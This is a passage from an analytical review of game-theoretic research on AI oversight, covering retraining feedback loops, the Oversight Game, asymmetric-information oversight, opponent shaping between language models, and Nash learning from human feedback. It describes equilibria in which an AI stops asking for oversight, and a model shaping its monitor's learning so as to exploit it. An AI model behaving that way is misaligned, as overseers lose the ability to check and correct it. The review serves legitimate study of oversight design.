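A separate judge that read only the request and the user's reaction did not reliably solve the problem. In three of five runs, one version of the judge counted polite thanks as success on the first night. The model was then trained on one to three failed attempts, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. It rarely bought anything after that, so nearly all the attempts it could learn from were failures. This is close to a very bad stable point. A stricter judge kept four of five runs near the best score for two weeks, but those runs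 had so few examples to learn from that their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60.

The users followed the same behavioural rules throughout each run, so the decline did not require their goals to change. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among the lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed the task, and 80% of the lessons were failures for which they had thanked it. The models were tiny, though, and in the store they mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products.

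### Could anyone measure ε for an overseer?

In Hardt's linear model without a penalty, ε is the latest change in the model divided by the previous change. The sequence 0, 1, 1.5 gives 0.5/1 = 0.5, and 0, 1, 2.2 gives 1.2/1 = 1.2. The loop diverges when this ratio is above 1, so three versions are enough to detect divergence before it has gone far. For a larger model, the same calculation uses changes in its predictions on a common set of inputs.

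This method is harder to apply to people who rate a language model. Suppose raters ignore the model, but their standards drift so that average ratings are 1, then 2, then 3. Retraining from zero gives 0, 1, 2, 3, and the method estimates ε as 1 when the true value is 0. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the response if it varies over time. Developers also change the training data and the base model between versions. As retraining settles, the changes from one round to the next become small compared with the noise in the ratings.

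The paired deployments described earlier would remove the shared drift if both versions ran in the same week with randomly assigned raters. They would still give only a lower bound on ε, because the theorem's ε covers every pair of models the developer might deploy. A few comparisons could therefore show that people respond too strongly for the theorem to apply, but not that they respond weakly enough. The result would be most useful for a reward model, which predicts ratings, because its loss can be strongly convex in its predictions. The language model trained against those predictions is also part of the feedback loop, and its training may not meet the theorem's conditions.

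### Responses that depend on the past

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data distribution. But people form habits, and a reviewer who has used a reliable model for a year may check its output less than one who is new to it.

Suppose people move only a tenth of the way toward their full response of 1 + 1.2θ in each round. A one-round comparison of two versions then measures a sensitivity of 0.12, well below the limit of 1. But the rest of the response arrives later, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. The loop therefore diverges, and the distance doubles about every 35 rounds. To detect this, a developer would have to leave each version with its raters long enough for their habits to settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a theorem showing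 that retraining converges when responses have memory, provided that a more general form of sensitivity is small.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds in which users pick from a model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on their picks, and the users' preferences shift toward what the new model produces. If the developer uses only these picks, any kind of output with distinct features can take over once it has a large enough head start. If the developer mixes in enough reference data, the model and the preferences converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

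Wei and colleagues tested this by retraining an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cat images came to dominate. Retraining with 90% reference data kept all ten classes close to equal shares in both cases. However, the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per round in these runs, so at least 80% of the initial preference remained at the end. The preferred class would probably have come to dominate in much the same way if the users' preferences had been fixed.

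The theorem's limit on the share of users' picks in the training data is of little practical use here. It depends on how sharply users choose, and at the sharpness in these experiments it is only about one part in ten billion. Reference data kept the simulated system stable at a share of one tenth, far outside the range the proof covers, so a developer would have to find the necessary amount of reference data by experiment.

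## Games played by trained language models

The retraining theorems describe everyone's response with a single rule. Researchers can directly test whether such simple models predict what large networks do by having language models play a small game and comparing the outcome with equilibria calculated beforehand. The language models in these experiments have billions of weights, but the games are about as small as the ones in the theorems.

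### A potential shared by the AI and the overseer

Of the games tested, *The Oversight Game* comes closest to real oversight. The AI chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can intervene only when the AI asks and the human oversees, either by replacing the pretrained agent's proposed action or by shutting the system down.

Overman and Bayati, who designed the game, treat it as a Markov game, in which the players' choices determine their rewards and the odds of each possible next state. A player's value V is its expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The game is a Markov potential game if, for each starting state, there is a single function Φ of both policies with the following property: whenever one player alone changes its policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The values then have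 the form

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI), where U(AI) depends only on the human's policy  
V(human) = Φ + U(human), where U(human) depends only on the AI's policy

Suppose the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one state. The human's policy hasn't changed, so neither has U(AI), and the AI's whole gain comes from an increase in Φ. The human's value includes the same Φ, so it changes by the same amount plus any change in U(human).

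To control that last term, Overman and Bayati must also assume that U(human) does not fall when the AI stops asking. Formally, this means the human must not value being asked for its own sake, though they explain it as the idea that deferring lowers the agent's payoff. If a reviewer learns something worth 0.5 from each question, and asking lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1, then the AI gains 0.1 when it stops asking and the reviewer loses 0.5.

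The existence of Φ is a stronger requirement than it looks. Take a single decision in which the proposed action is worth x to the human and y to the AI, and shutdown is worth zero to both. Start with the AI playing and the human trusting, and change one choice at a time:

1. The AI asks. Nothing changes, because the human still trusts.
2. The human oversees and shuts the system down, which changes the human's value by −x.
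3. The AI goes back to playing, which changes its value by +y.
4. The human goes back to trusting, and nothing changes.

Φ is back at its starting value, so its changes must add up to zero, which means x = y. Any fixed penalty for asking or overseeing cancels out. The theorem therefore applies here only if the AI and the human already agree on what the action is worth, and it doesn't show that an AI with different goals will become cooperative. The paper's appendix describes a shutdown-only version in which the human may value the action more than the AI does, but by this calculation that version has a potential only when the two values are equal.

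The simplest way to obtain a potential is to give both players the same reward, which penalizes them when an unsafe action goes ahead, when the AI asks and when the human oversees. Φ is then the players' common value, both U terms are zero, and the theorem becomes trivial. A designer needs to know only the size of these penalties and which actions are unsafe, not the pretrained agent's original goal.

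The second theorem is about this shared reward. It assumes that at least one pair of policies is safe, meaning it never lets an unsafe action through. In the safe pair with the lowest expected penalty for asking and overseeing, neither player can reduce that penalty alone without risking an unsafe action, because otherwise a safe pair with a lower penalty would exist.

The theorem does not guarantee that learning finds this pair. If asking and overseeing each carry a payoff penalty, there is always another Nash equilibrium, in which the AI never asks and the human never oversees. A check requires both players, so neither gains by acting alone. Convergence theorems for Markov potential games guarantee that independent learners approach some Nash equilibrium, which could be the one without checks.

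### Two language models learn when to check

To test the design on language models, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, turned each scenario into a graph of about seven to ten situations. Typically, two or three of these situations were risky because the user's instructions left something out. In one scenario, the user wants party guests to have access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but gives no end time.

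An unchecked risky step caused harm with a probability of 70–95%, at a penalty of 18 to 50 points. Asking and overseeing cost 3 points each, and completing the task earned 30. Both players were copies of one frozen Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, each with its own LoRA adapter, and each answered with a single word. They trained separately on the shared reward in 114 scenarios, and the other 30 served as a test. The averages over ten runs were:

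| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer model oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer model oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Test reward | about −20 | +8.4 |

Overman and Bayati do not report a violation rate for this test, but the table implies that both models took the actions needed for a check at 70% or more of the risky steps before training, and at 99.2% or more afterwards.

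The published baselines were calculated rather than run. For the smart-lock scenario, they are −32 points for never checking, about −18 for checking everything and about +21 for checking only the risky steps. The last figure seems too high. A complete check deducts 6 points, and the first complete check ends the task early 30% of the time, so the stated rewards imply a score between 10.5 and 12.6. The trained models' average of 8.4 across the test scenarios may therefore be closer to the best possible result than the published baseline suggests.

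The models' high initial rate of checking also helped. In the smart-lock scenario, leaving the end time unchecked loses 30 points on average, while doing either half of a check loses 3. Each model therefore gains from doing its half if the other does its own at least about 10% of the time. The models started at about 85%, probably because their prompts already told them to ask or oversee when a step was ambiguous or risky. The experiment did not show what happens when both start below 10%, where the same incentives would lead them to stop checking.

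The training method also simplified the game by rewarding each decision only for the points received at that step. This works here because the penalty follows immediately, but it would not teach an AI to ask about an action whose harm appears ten steps later.

Overman and Bayati do report violations for a simpler test, in which the players' policies were tables of probabilities. An agent had learned a route across a grid before lava appeared on it, and the overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28%.

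Violations also fell to zero when the players' rewards differed slightly because asking reduced the AI's reward by 0.05 and overseeing reduced the human's by 0.5. For games like this, the paper proves that a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private part of either player's reward. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200 points, four times the penalty for entering lava, which is too weak to explain why the agents stayed safe.

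The language-model result depends a lot on the interface, which reduces each network's policy at any step to a single probability, of asking or of overseeing, however many weights the network has. A low parameter count can't explain the result, since a rank-16 adapter for a model of this size has millions of trained parameters. The shared reward also makes this a potential game by design, and a company can't assume that its reviewers and its model share a reward.

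A language model played the human, so the experiment did not test how people would respond. Both players were copies of the same model, so they were likely to find the same steps risky. Human reviewers get tired and may not recognise the danger the AI is asking about. Overman and Bayati gave the human no way to override an AI that plays instead of asking, because they wanted to study why an AI would defer voluntarily. The interface therefore offers no protection against an AI that has learned not to ask.

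### When each side knows something the other does not

In July 2026, Yunjin Tong published *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, which keeps the four choices and the shared reward. Only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is dangerous. The physical situation does not carry over between rounds, so the single-round game can be solved exactly.

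In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to fail, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%. To her, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value is +49 and she would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot proceeds without asking, and the load falls.

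The same outcome is best for both players, but neither can do better by changing only its own choice. They are stuck in the equilibrium without any checks, which also exists in the original game.

The outcome changes if the robot and its operator both understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a danger. The operator can then infer from the question alone that she should stop the robot. Asking is worthwhile if the robot believes there is more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, that its operator minds such accidents. An operator who ignores what the question implies will intervene only if her own estimate of the danger is above 34%. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm.

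A question from the AI works as a warning only if the AI rarely asks when there is no danger. In the tool-use experiment, training made the AI behave this way. If a quarter of all steps are risky, a question from the untrained AI raises the probability that the step is risky from 25% to about 39%, and a question from the trained AI raises it to about 89%.

Because the reward is shared, part of the original guarantee still holds. Averaged over what the players don't know, any change that raises the AI's value also raises the human's, and the best joint policy is still an equilibrium. But unsafe actions are no longer guaranteed to be blocked. If the robot believes there is less than a 12% chance that its operator minds accidents, even the best joint policy lets it proceed when it knows the bracket will fail.

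Over several rounds, the operator can learn from the accidents she sees. In the example, nine out of ten attempts with a failing bracket end in an accident that never happens with a sound shelf, so she would learn quickly, but only after some harm. The robot can also keep asking until she takes the warning into account. Tong proves that if she does so one round late, asking at every dangerous round is better than never asking when a higher threshold is met. This threshold is 12% divided by the discount factor, or about 13% for a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy over many rounds is still unknown, and Tong's paper contains no experiments.

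### One language model shapes another's learning

In both oversight games, the players share most or all of their reward. When players share less of it, one may try to influence how the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The machine that steered people in the Washington experiments did something similar. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested opponent shaping in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using two copies of the two-billion-weight language model Gemma 2, which they trained through rank-2 LoRA adapters.

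The models played repeated games with two moves each, in episodes of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner updated its adapter after every episode to raise its own reward, treating its opponent as fixed. A shaper updated once every five episodes to raise its total reward across them. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that made the opponent's later versions easier to exploit. The shaper's prompt included a count of past outcomes, but it had no access to the opponent's weights or learning rule.

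Besides matching pennies, the games included:

- the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate
- chicken, in which each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a collision is worst for both
- the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag pays most but requires both players, while hunting a hare is safe

The average rewards per round after training were:

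| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Two ordinary learners behaved much as the theory of small games predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. In chicken, each run ended at one of the two equilibria in which only one player swerves. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten runs ended with both players hunting hares. In matching pennies, their strategies oscillated around the equilibrium.

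Opponents facing a shaper earned less than they could have in two of the games. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma earns at least 1 per round, and one who chooses at random in matching pennies earns zero on average. The opponents earned less than this, so they were not playing a best reply, and the outcome was not a Nash equilibrium. This may be because a network that almost always chooses one move gets little training data showing that the other is better. Training the opponent further against a frozen shaper would show whether it eventually learns a better reply.

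The result held when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how often the opponent initially cooperated. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not produce the effect.

Shaping can also help both players, as it did in the stag hunt. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 5.88 and its opponent 2.86, while two ordinary learners earned 1 each.

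A company that retrains a monitor after each batch of interactions is in the position of the ordinary learner. The monitored model has the shaper's incentive only if its reward is summed across several versions of the monitor. Developers can remove this incentive by calculating the reward separately for each version, although Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows that influence can increase reward even within a single step. The experiment used one small model and one-word moves, so it's unclear how well shaping works between larger models that can also negotiate or make threats.

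### Prompted models in two economic games

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro play two games with known equilibria. The copies adapted to what they read between rounds while their weights stayed fixed, whereas the models in the experiments above learned by changing their weights.

In the Kelly game, agents bid for a resource. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares and earn 0.9 each.

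In the Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and each additional unit lowers every firm's profit per unit. Firm *i* earns bᵢxᵢ − xᵢX, where xᵢ is its own output and X is the total. With two firms and b = 15, each produces 5 at the Nash equilibrium and earns 25. If each produced 3.75, both would earn 28.1.

Whether play converged to the Nash equilibrium depended on the prompt:

| Instruction | Result |
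|---|---|
| Maximize this round's payoff | Play approached the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximize the total over many rounds | Agents changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves |
| No time horizon stated | Play was unstable |
| Maximize the total, with advice on how to cooperate | Play approached the best joint outcome |

Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate if the prompt gives them several rounds and makes clear that the game isn't zero-sum. However, the cooperative prompt for the Kelly game told agents to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents may therefore have cooperated partly because the prompt told them to.

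In a two-firm Cournot game, the agents each cut their output from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds. The experimenters then made one firm produce 5.625, its best reply to 3.75. The other agent raised its output to 5 and returned to 3.75 after the first firm cut its output to 2.5. The agents stopped cooperating as the last round approached. In games with more agents, play became erratic when they could see only the total of everyone's actions, even though an agent needs only that total and its own action to work out its payoff.

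Even convergence under the one-round prompt may not extend to larger groups. If all N firms in the Cournot game switch to their best replies at the same time, each round multiplies a shared deviation from equilibrium by −(N − 1)/2. The deviation halves with two firms, stays the same size with three and grows with four or more. Smaller adjustments would restore convergence, as they did in the game of checks and caution with a = b = 2.

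Yao and colleagues also estimate how much each agent cares about the others' payoffs and how strongly it avoids unequal actions. But each move gives only one equation for these two unknowns, so many combinations fit equally well, and the estimates summarise the moves without establishing the motives behind them. For example, when an agent produced 4 against an opponent's 5, the move fits a weight of 0.4 on the opponent's payoff with no aversion to inequality, or a weight of 0.6 with an aversion of 1.

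These results come mainly from a few example runs, but they show that a prompted model's behaviour cannot be predicted from the payoffs alone, because the instructions partly determine its objective. Isa and colleagues found something similar in experiments with people, who reached different outcomes when the same game was displayed differently.

### Training a model against its own answers

Nash learning from human feedback treats the training of a language model as a zero-sum game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the answer people prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium policy, whose answers people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. Ordinary RLHF usually gives each answer a score, which can't represent cyclic preferences. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. If these three preferences are equally strong,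 the equilibrium policy in Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

When gradient play circles an equilibrium, the average of the policies over the course of training may still approach it. But developers normally deploy the latest network, so researchers look for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium as training continues.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence with high probability for a simple self-play method. The proof covers policies that depend on adjustable parameters, which is more realistic than assuming that training changes the answer probabilities directly. The paper also identifies a possible stability problem and addresses it with a proximal point method. Each stage of this method adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy, works toward the solution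 of the resulting game, and then centres the next penalty on the new policy.

The zero-sum game with cost xy shows why a proximal step helps. With a step size of 0.5, an exact proximal step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 0.89, while a simultaneous gradient step multiplies it by 1.12. The paper also uses the method to train language models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the extra-gradient method for the same kind of game.

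The payoffs in this game are expensive to learn because they come from people's comparisons of answers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a learner has to choose both informative answers and opponents that expose the parts of the game it knows least about. The paper describes the theory of learning such games online as still limited.

The main limitation for oversight is that the raters' fixed preferences define the payoffs, and the raters themselves are not players. A convergence proof therefore covers a model that adjusts to its own answers, but not one whose raters change their standards in response.

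### Which kinds of transfer the tests support

In all of these studies, a large network plays a game with simple, known rules. The studies can show whether a result from a small game still holds when the player is a large policy, but not whether such a game accurately models real oversight.

*The Oversight Game* is evidence that a design remedy transfers, since two trained language models learned to check risky steps through an interface that came from a small game model. It is weaker evidence that a sufficient condition transfers. The language models settled as theorems about potential games predict for simpler policies, but they started close to the good equilibrium and trained on immediate rewards. Tong's version adds a warning that nobody has yet tested on language models.

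The shaping experiments suggest that when two language models play each other, as in low-dimensional games, a learner that treats its opponent as fixed can end up worse off than if it had ignored the opponent altogether. The ordinary learners' results in the prisoner's dilemma also support a numerical prediction, but only for a game whose payoffs the experimenters set. In the Kelly and Cournot games, the Nash prediction held for agents told to consider one round at a time and failed under other instructions.

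Nash learning from human feedback provides the best case for a sufficient condition for transfer, because its convergence proof covers policies with adjustable parameters. Extending that proof to oversight would require a game in which the raters also learn and their payoffs partly align with the model's.
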